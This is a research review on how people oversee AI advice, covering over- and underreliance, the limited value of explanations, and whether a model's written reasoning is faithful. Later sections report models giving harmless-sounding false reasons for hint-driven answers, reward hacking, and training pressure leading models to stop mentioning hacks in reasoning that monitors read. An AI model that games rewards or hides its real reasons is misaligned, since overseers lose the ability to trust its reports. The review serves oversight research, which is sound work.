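Researchers have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in auditing and other professions. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* defines it as discounting a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person.

One of the largest experiments with professionals found a great deal of underreliance. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people. "Job applicants" had already spent five minutes adding up numbers, and "borrowers" had received money and decided how much to return. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done many sums or returned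 a lot. Two-thirds of the professionals saw an AI's overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic behind it, such as education or income.

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those who had the AI earned no more than those without it.

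Rejecting profitable advice isn't always a mistake. One version of the AI took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A manager could reasonably refuse such advice and accept the lower pay. But the professionals were no more likely to follow a version that ignored gender and nationality, so objections to discrimination do not explain most of the refusals. In interviews, participants said that they got no feedback on their own or the AI's performance and wanted more guidance on when to override it.

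Physicians can also fail to use good advice. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed up to six cases in an hour, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access therefore gained about 2 of those 16 points. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap came from rejecting correct advice, because some physicians may never have asked the model the right question.

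Experience may increase underreliance while it reduces overreliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice. Experienced radiologists would show this pattern if they were simply less willing to accept any AI advice. But in Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists were the most accurate group whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so experience seems to have made them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Moderate experience helped little. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the moderately experienced group rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, five percentage points more than the inexperienced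 group.

Comparing the harm from accepting wrong advice with the harm from rejecting correct advice requires both error rates from the same people, and few studies of professionals report both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a general experiment on AI advice, reports both. Its AI was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the incorrect advice.

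Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, the participants would have been right in 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9% of trials, 11 points below what they would have achieved by accepting all of the AI's advice. They accepted most of the AI's wrong advice, but they lost more by rejecting its good advice.

A more accurate AI makes this worse. If people with the same habits worked with a system that was right 95% of the time, then in every 100 outputs they would wrongly reject about 26 correct ones and catch about 2 errors, for a final accuracy of 71%. In some comparisons, AI systems are already much more accurate than doctors at difficult diagnoses. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 of those cases.

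Counting correct answers treats the two errors as equally serious. They were not in the breast-screening study, where one could delay a cancer diagnosis and the other meant a needless recall.

### Right and wrong advice, equally opaque

None of the main experiments in this section shows that opacity caused the errors. Qazi and colleagues varied whether ChatGPT's recommendations were right, but not how much of the model's reasoning either group could see. In the drug experiments, every physician saw only a label, without reasons. Gaudeul and colleagues showed everyone who received an AI recommendation the grades behind it, and professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. But no group saw only the overall grade, so we can't tell whether the detail mattered.

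Causes other than opaque reasoning could explain much of what happened. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case. Those in the drug experiments had no knowledge of the disease to rely on. The Greek teachers had little to gain from a careful check, and they left errors in place even though the checklist gave them everything they needed to find the correct grade without seeing how the supposed AI had arrived at 5. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, mentions varying the amount of explanation as a possible next step for that research.

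To isolate the effect of opacity, researchers have to give two groups the same advice, both right and wrong, and show the reasoning to only one group. They need to include right advice because seeing the reasoning might only make people more or less willing to accept any advice. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this design, but they used volunteers and an explanation that anyone could check. A trial reported in McKnight's Senior Living varied both the advice and the explanation with clinicians. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

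## Do explanations help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

If reviewers accept wrong outputs because they can't see the reasons for them, then showing them reasons ought to help. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies of explained AI advice, all on tasks where people sort cases into categories. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

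People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.28 to 0.76), based on about 4,589 participants. But that difference includes the effect of the AI's answer itself. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw an explanation did just 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 participants.

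If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the AI's advice with an explanation would do better than about 70% of people without help, but better than only about 54% of people who saw the answer alone. If explanations made no difference, the second figure would be 50%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred.

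Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study for flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result. The added gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The gain in the low-risk studies could easily be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

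The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Compared with showing the answer alone, the effect was 0.11 for lists of the factors behind the answer, 0.07 for similar past examples, and −0.02 for descriptions of what would have to change for the AI to answer differently. Haag did not include written rationales, although language models now produce them for almost any answer. The meta-analysis also measured only how often decisions were correct, so an average near zero could mean that explanations have no effect, or that they help with some outputs and hurt with others.

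### How more agreement can raise accuracy

When a task has only two possible answers, an explanation changes a reviewer's accuracy by

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = a\,\Delta H - (1-a)\,\Delta F$$

Here $a$ is the share of the AI's outputs that are right, $\Delta H$ is the change in the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and $\Delta F$ is the change in the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Accuracy can rise even as the reviewer catches fewer errors if most of the extra outputs they accept are right, as in the earlier example of the persuasive rationale.

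In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's help. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and how confident it was, and all but one group also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

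Compared with having no AI, seeing only the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. When people also saw a written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1, so the explanation itself added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which announced the study's publication in Nature Medicine in August 2026, gives the combined figures as the effects of explanations.

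*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested written explanations on a different task. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Half of them also read the model's explanation. Those who did accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% for people without explanations. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% for people without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

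The table shows what each kind of explanation added to the AI's bare answer, in percentage points.

| Explanation | AI accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (skin) | 83% | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Similar images (skin) | 83% | +2.3 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Written text (skin) | 83% | +4.8 | +6.5 | +2.9 |
| Written text (cars) | 75% | +4.7 | +2.3 | +2.9 |

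Written explanations raised accuracy by the same amount in both experiments, but with the skin images they increased reviewers' agreement with the AI more when it was wrong than when it was right. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. By the formula, the skin-image explanations would raise accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time.

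The car experiment looks slightly better for explanations. On signal detection measures, discrimination rose from 0.27 to 0.35 and the acceptance threshold fell from −0.39 to −0.49. The researchers found no clear sign that the effect of explanations differed between right and wrong advice, and the 95% interval for the gain in accuracy extends down to zero.

Another reason overall accuracy is a poor guide in the skin task is that most of the improvement from AI help came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles. A missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm may only lead to an unnecessary doctor's visit, so a few extra missed cancers could outweigh a larger drop in false alarms.

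### What made the text convincing

In the skin experiment, an image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a separate language model that can process images, then wrote the explanations. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's reasoning, so its explanations could be accurate about the mole but did not show how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

When the classifier was wrong, this produced reasons that were hard for a layperson to fault. In one case it labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. The explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half", a standard warning sign. The mole did look irregular, but harmless moles of that type often do. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations contained few invented signs and more often relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present.

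Laypeople had trouble judging the quality of these written explanations. When the AI was right, they trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the gap was more noticeable among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts were more convinced by vague or generic explanations. Vague explanations are hard to contradict by looking at the mole.

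Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested directly whether more persuasive wording does more damage. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time, and some also saw its explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

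The researchers expected persuasive text to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately, but accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The extremely persuasive version had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off. People also took the longest to answer after reading that version.

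An exploratory analysis suggests why more reliance did not bring more accuracy. People with explanations accepted more of the AI's predictions, but much of the increase came from wrong ones. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time and reviewers accept 3 percentage points more of its right predictions and 7 points more of its wrong ones, their accuracy doesn't change. The analysis wasn't planned in advance, so it needs to be repeated. Still, if plain explanations raise agreement as much as persuasive ones do, asking a model for a more measured tone won't solve the problem.

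### Rejecting good proposals for stated reasons

The strongest evidence from a working organisation comes from a field experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In it, 228 reviewers made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals. The proposals were real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* reports that 72 of the reviewers were experts and 156 were not.

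One group of screeners worked alone. A second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and a third saw the same recommendations with written reasons. Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to choose what the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions than those who worked alone, judging by an expert panel's ratings. Adding reasons made screeners follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further.

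A later version of the research is less favourable to rationales. As *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises it, recommendations alone improved on human-only screening, but the same recommendations with rationales did not.

The difference is largest for good proposals that the AI recommended rejecting. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners overrode these recommendations 80% of the time when they saw no reasons and 40% when they did. The reasons therefore tripled the share of mistaken rejections that screeners accepted, from 20% to 60%.

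That would be a very large effect, but Ayoubi gave the figures in a podcast, without a margin of error. There were only 48 proposals, so the AI cannot have wrongly rejected many, and the result may depend on a few of them. A rejection counted as wrong if the expert panel disagreed with it, since nobody knew which projects would succeed.

In their newer paper, the researchers argue that narratives work "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). In an earlier analysis, they found that screeners agreed with the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. For instance, a screener who reads that a project has no clear market, an untested design and a weak team may see little point in opening the application again. But the same model wrote all three criticisms, and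 they may all come from one misreading of the proposal.

*Innovating with Generative AI* concludes that the cleanest design for screening is to leave rationales out. This makes sense when screeners can read the whole proposal and judge it themselves. It is less attractive when the reviewer needs to know what an output is based on, as the pneumonia doctor did, because a recommendation alone doesn't show this.

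### Does expertise protect a reviewer?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the time. With its help, the physicians' first choice was correct in about 33% of cases, up from 11.5%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever explanation they saw.

The researchers see this as evidence that expertise protects people from persuasive errors. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas less experienced people may take it as a reason to believe the answer. This is a plausible reason why the same text might help one reader and mislead another.

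The physicians' results support it less than they seem to, because people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Their accuracy rose by about 21 points across all cases, which means about 27 points on the cases where the AI was right, so they replaced roughly 30% of their wrong answers there with the AI's correct ones. If they gave up their right answers just as readily when the AI was wrong, their accuracy on those cases would fall by only 3 or 4 points, which is hard to detect when each physician saw two or three of them. The physicians also ended up far less accurate than the AI, so they may have been reluctant to follow its advice, whether good or bad.

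To compare people on the same task, the researchers recruited 320 medical students and counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. More students than physicians were deferential. But someone who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the disease would also count as deferential whenever the AI was wrong. The students may have looked more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

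Written explanations improved the physicians' accuracy less than the other kinds of support did. The gain was 8.1 points smaller than with the AI's answer alone, though this difference could be chance. The explanations may still have helped physicians recognize when they were right, which would help them choose which cases need a second opinion. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Some of this improvement may have come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation, since the comparison was with no AI.

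Seeing the AI's diagnosis before giving one's own may also affect deference. Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's diagnosis first and then reconsidered their decision without it. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the AI first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Laypeople who saw the AI first were also more deferential, by 8.4 points on average, but the effect was unclear after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

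The experiment assigned people to one order or the other at random, so differences in skill are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison with students. However, it divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, and a 19-point rise in a group that size is about four people. Final accuracy did not differ clearly between the two orders for either physicians or laypeople. The abstract of the Nature Medicine version, as listed by Stanford University, is suitably cautious in saying that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

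### How people misread explanations

An explanation can also give a reviewer false beliefs that the answer alone would not. Factor lists can do this because their numbers look simple but have a rather technical meaning. SHAP, one of the most common methods for producing these lists, divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages how far each one moves the prediction.

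Suppose a lending model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10%. For one applicant, the model predicts 20% if it knows only her low income, 20% if it knows only her high debts, and 24% if it knows both. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 points if it comes second, so its share is

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(20-10) + (24-20)\big] = 7$$

Income also gets 7 points, and the two shares account for the whole rise from 10% to 24%. A loan officer who sees "+7" next to debt could easily conclude that with ordinary debts the applicant's risk would be 17%. The model would actually predict 20%, because her income would still be low.

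The officer might also conclude that paying off the debt would make her less likely to default. But the model has learned only that people with high debts default more often, and the debt may not be the cause. In the pneumonia case, a factor list would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could have concluded that asthma protects patients.

Technical training doesn't prevent such mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using tools that explain models and surveyed another 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. If people who build models misread these tools, a caseworker shown a list of factors is unlikely to do better.

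Explanations can also draw attention away from the case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how much weight people gave different pieces of information, sometimes for the worse.

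Some participants in the car-price experiment saw separate assessments based on a car's photographs and on its technical details, alongside the overall advice. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have misread the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. The same language model also produced both assessments, so they could share the same mistakes.

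Showing participants conflicting assessments made almost no difference. Nobody had told them whether the conflict was a reason to doubt the advice. In this experiment it wasn't, so ignoring it was reasonable. Other systems may give conflicting assessments more often when they are wrong, and their reviewers would need to know that.

An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the AI's answer is right. Spitzer and colleagues (2025) studied 160 people who worked with an AI that sometimes gave incorrect explanations. When these came with correct advice, people picked up faulty reasoning and performed worse when they later did the task themselves. A reviewer's records would not reveal this problem at the time, because every accepted answer was correct.

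### When explanations expose errors

An explanation helps a reviewer find mistakes only if explanations of wrong outputs look different from those of right ones. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its rationale seems convincing for 90% of right outputs and 85% of wrong ones. After reading a convincing rationale, the reviewer should raise their estimate that the output is right from 80% to only 81%. If only 20% of wrong outputs came with a convincing rationale, that estimate should rise to 95%, and an output with an unconvincing rationale would have only a one in three chance of being right.

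The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to the second case, since the path to a wrong exit always crossed a wall. Language models' rationales are often nearer to the first, because the models give fluent reasons even for wrong answers, but the text can still contain visible faults. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier work in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular.

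A reviewer may also notice what an explanation leaves out. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people rated houses with the help of a system that showed the evidence for its prediction, and they compared that evidence with the details of each house. One participant rejected a prediction because "the house is very old which is overlooked by the model". Reviewers can do this only if they have the relevant facts in a form they can read and know enough to see that a missing fact is important, and the laypeople in the skin experiment lacked both. Noticing an omission doesn't guarantee a better decision, since the participant might have given the age of the house too much weight.

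Specialists are more likely to have that knowledge, and explanations have helped some of them. Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma had a balanced accuracy 2.8 points higher with an AI that gave reasons than with a standard AI. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to cancers and harmless moles. The gain is modest, but larger than one would expect from Haag's average for adding reasons to a bare answer.

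Haag suggests that an explanation has to fit the task. For example, describing what would change the AI's answer might help someone exploring options but slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. This could be why no type of explanation worked best across 33 studies, but Haag could not test the idea because most of the studies did not report the necessary details.

Explanations can also reveal problems other than inaccurate predictions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) gave participants acting as lenders an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned more. Judged only by profit, these overrides would count as underreliance, but the participants had learned what the prediction was based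 on and objected to it.

When their own bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid their loans, participants asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This effect faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that people were avoiding unwelcome news about discrimination. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations gave them new information and improved their decisions. Optional explanations may therefore do little to help reviewers, who can skip them in the cases where reading them would change their minds.

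## Can people tell from a model's written reasoning how it reached its answer?

In the skin experiment, GPT-4V wrote explanations for diagnoses that a different model had made. A model's written reasoning should be a better guide to how it reached its answer, because the same model writes both, and it writes the reasoning first, so the reasoning can shape the answer.

A model's written reasoning can show reviewers how it reached its answer only if the text is faithful to what produced the answer and the reviewers read it correctly. Readers can misjudge a faithful text, though training might make this less common. Training can't reveal a reason the model never wrote down, so even a careful reader can come away from an unfaithful text with a false belief.

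### A test of reading

In 2025, three researchers tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They took texts that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written while solving 15 school maths problems, and deleted single sentences to see what changed.

Let $q$ be the problem, let $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ be the sentences written so far, and let $g$ give the sentence that the model writes next. With sentence $s_i$ deleted, the model writes

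$$s_t^{(-i)} = g(q, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, s_{i+1}, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

in place of $s_t$. The later sentence depends on $s_i$ if $s_t$ and $s_t^{(-i)}$ differ greatly in meaning, which a language model rated on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B without any randomness, so only the deletion could have changed the sentence.

Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a reasoning text up to a highlighted sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences it depended on. As a clue, the question also showed how the highlighted sentence would have begun without the correct earlier sentence.

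Participants got 29% of questions right on average, against 25% for guessing, a difference of two questions out of 50. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Having a scientific background, more education or more experience with AI made no clear difference, nor did spending longer on a question.

Pooling the answers helped somewhat. Across all 50 questions, the most popular choice was correct 20 times (40%), compared with the 12 or 13 expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was also correct 40% of the time (the paper's abstract says 42%). The researchers call the consensus "a shared illusion", but luck alone would seldom produce 20 correct answers, so the group had some ability to identify the right sentence.

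### What the 29% measures

One question used a problem about a man who buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 arrived at $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Participants had to pick the earlier sentence that this one depended on, and at least half chose the one that works out the reduced price of $3. The correct answer was "Okay, let's see", the model's opening words. When the researchers deleted those words, the model left out "Wait, is that right?" and went straight to the total cost.

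Nobody reading for meaning would pick that sentence, because it has no content. Perhaps it set a chatty, self-questioning style that the model then kept up, but that is a guess.

The definition also gives odd results when a model repeats itself. In a problem about the sheep in three cities, Qwen3-32B wrote twice that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and then multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by 4. At least half of the participants said that the multiplication depended on the first mention. This counted as wrong, because the model could still use the second mention when the first was deleted. Deleting only the second might also have changed nothing, and then the multiplication would count as depending on neither, even though it uses the fact stated in both.

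Some of the participants' correct answers also have little to do with logic. In a problem about a dance class, most participants rightly said that "16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on an earlier sentence saying the model would calculate 25% of 16. Without that sentence, the model still set out to find 25% of 16, but using the decimal 0.25, a different method that gives the same result.

So the low score mostly shows that people can't predict how a deletion will change a model's wording. They may have understood the arithmetic well, since the test didn't measure that. Understanding the arithmetic is enough for someone who only wants to check the sum, but not for someone who needs to know what the model would have done otherwise, such as a loan officer wondering whether a single late payment decided the outcome. For that purpose, the result is a warning that the sentence that looks most relevant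 may be one the model didn't need.

Scores also varied with the model that wrote the text. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that the sentences people found important in those texts tended to be the dispensable ones. Because the two models' scores differ by 17 points, an average four points above chance is weak evidence about reasoning text in general.

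Easy maths problems may also be a poor test of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* describes 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues deleted parts of a model's reasoning text, or inserted mistakes, and then let the model continue. Accuracy fell sharply, especially on difficult benchmarks. A model that can solve a school sum without writing out the steps has less need of the text. On harder problems it probably relies on the text more, which could make the important steps easier to recognise, but readers would also have far more text to search.

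### Finding a mistake in the text

Most reviewers use reasoning text more simply, to check for mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied how well 50 people could do this when GPT-5 laid out its reasoning in six formats. These included plain step-by-step text, an explicit plan followed by the solution, and a breakdown into smaller problems solved in order. The test problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions that required combining several pieces of information.

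The researchers planted one error in some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants had to find the faulty step and say what was wrong with it.

Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in plain text. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged more correct reasoning as wrong, and they had high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to check it. Plans and subproblems make reasoning look organised whether or not the steps are right. They can also give a suspicious reader more places to imagine an error. An organisation that chose a format by asking its reviewers what they liked would probably end up with one that makes errors harder to find.

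The experiment is better evidence of how the formats compare than of how many mistakes reviewers would catch at work. Lim and colleagues started with 140 problems and kept the 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, which probably removed the hardest problems. Each faulty text contained exactly one error, and the researchers checked by hand that a person could point to it. By contrast, a model that misunderstands a question from the start may make no further mistakes and still reach a wrong answer.

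### Reasons that models leave out

A planted error at least appears in the written reasoning, but a model can also be influenced by something it never writes down. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could give biased answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined the problem in reasoning models, which routinely write out long chains of thought.

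In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into a model's written reasoning, so they knew it was there. They then tested whether it affected the model's output and whether the output acknowledged its influence.

Researchers asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 requests, one item nearly always appeared in the answer (Einstein, for example, in the list of scientists). They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning text, and the model continued as though it had written the sentence itself. An "extreme" hint was to avoid Einstein because he was human and the model hated humans. A "plausible" hint gave a milder reason, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

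The researchers collected 100 answers per request from each model, both with and without the hints, for a total of 45,000. For the 30,000 answers given with a hint, they then asked why the model had not mentioned the missing item.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, extreme hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item listed, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
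| Model admits the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Model admits the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The hints had a large effect on the answers, so reasoning text does influence what a model answers. But on average the models gave the extreme reason in only 8% of their replies and the plausible one in 40%. In the rest, they tended to give a respectable reason, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields.

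The admission rates are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report a follow-up for every answer with a hint, including answers that still contained the item, such as Einstein, and so had no omission to explain. If those answers were all counted as failures to admit the reason, DeepSeek-R1's admission rate for plausible hints would rise from 35% to about 63% once they are excluded. Its rate for extreme hints would still be only 7%, so the main result holds.

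In this experiment, the model's later explanation was unfaithful, but its reasoning text did contain the planted reason that drove the answer. Claude also gave an unfaithful explanation when it described carrying the 1 in a sum that it had worked out another way. A reviewer who could read the reasoning text would have seen the hatred of humans in plain English, while one who could only ask the model for its reasons would usually have heard something harmless. A model's answer to "why did you do that?" is therefore a new output that needs checking like any other.

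Hao and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that directions they associate with flattery and deception were strongly active during the false explanations. They take this as a sign that the behaviour is systematic. They may be right, but a pattern that accompanies deception in one setting could also appear when a model is merely making something up.

### What happens when training puts pressure on the text

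The way a developer trains a model can make its written reasoning less faithful. Developers reward models for doing well on tasks, and models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means finding shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the job, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. If a model openly discusses the shortcut in its reasoning, developers may be tempted to penalise it for that discussion as well.

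Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, estimates what happens when training acts directly on a model's reasoning text. Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning text fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

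Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and its written reasoning mentioned about 89 and omitted about 11. If a 26% rise in telltale features means 26% more shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 omitted. Someone who counted only the mentioned ones would see shortcuts fall by 10%, when the total had risen by 26% and the number omitted had quadrupled.

In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning text, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate throughout. This makes it much more likely that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, but two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

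A model's written reasoning gets cleaner as it becomes less informative. A developer who knows how the model was trained might suspect that the reasoning leaves things out, but a reviewer reading it later would have no reason to.

### Useful for oversight, weak as an explanation

Researchers disagree about how far overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models that think in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety, because overseers can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They expect this monitoring to miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method does, and recommend using it alongside those methods.

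*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues, takes the opposing view. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarises a similar paper, which argues that some unfaithfulness is unavoidable in the type of neural network behind today's language models. Such a network does many computations at once, spread across its parts, whereas people want a step-by-step explanation in words. On this account, even a model with no tendency to hide anything would have to leave most of its computation out of that explanation.

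Much of the disagreement goes away once looking for evidence that something is wrong is kept separate from explaining why the model gave its answer. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 10% of tasks and never mentions one that it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, as in the early part of Google's run, a reader who sees no shortcut mentioned can lower the estimated chance that it took one from 10% to 1.2%. If it leaves out 36.4%, the estimate falls only to 3.9%. The later text is less useful for monitoring but still well worth reading. In both cases, the reader still can't tell from such a text why the model gave its answer.

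Monitoring also doesn't depend on human readers. In experiments with OpenAI's o3-mini, a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning text to look for reward hacking in coding tasks. This could work far better than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs. People's poor score on the reading test is therefore a weak argument against monitoring. A monitor can spot a stated plan to cheat without knowing which earlier sentence led to it.

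The two sides have yet to settle how much a model needs its written reasoning. If a model can only do a task by writing out the steps, those steps must be somewhere in the text. Lanham's experiments fit this, since damaging the text did the most harm on difficult benchmarks. The argument is weaker for a bias or preference, which can sway an answer without requiring any extra steps.

*State over Tokens* (2025) raises a deeper objection. A language model produces its text a small piece at a time, using what it has written so far to produce the next piece. The paper therefore describes reasoning text as a stored state of the computation, which carries forward only what the next piece requires. Similarly, a person's jottings during a long calculation help them finish it without recording how they thought. The paper adds that the model could be using the words as a code of its own, with meanings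 different from the ones we read in them.

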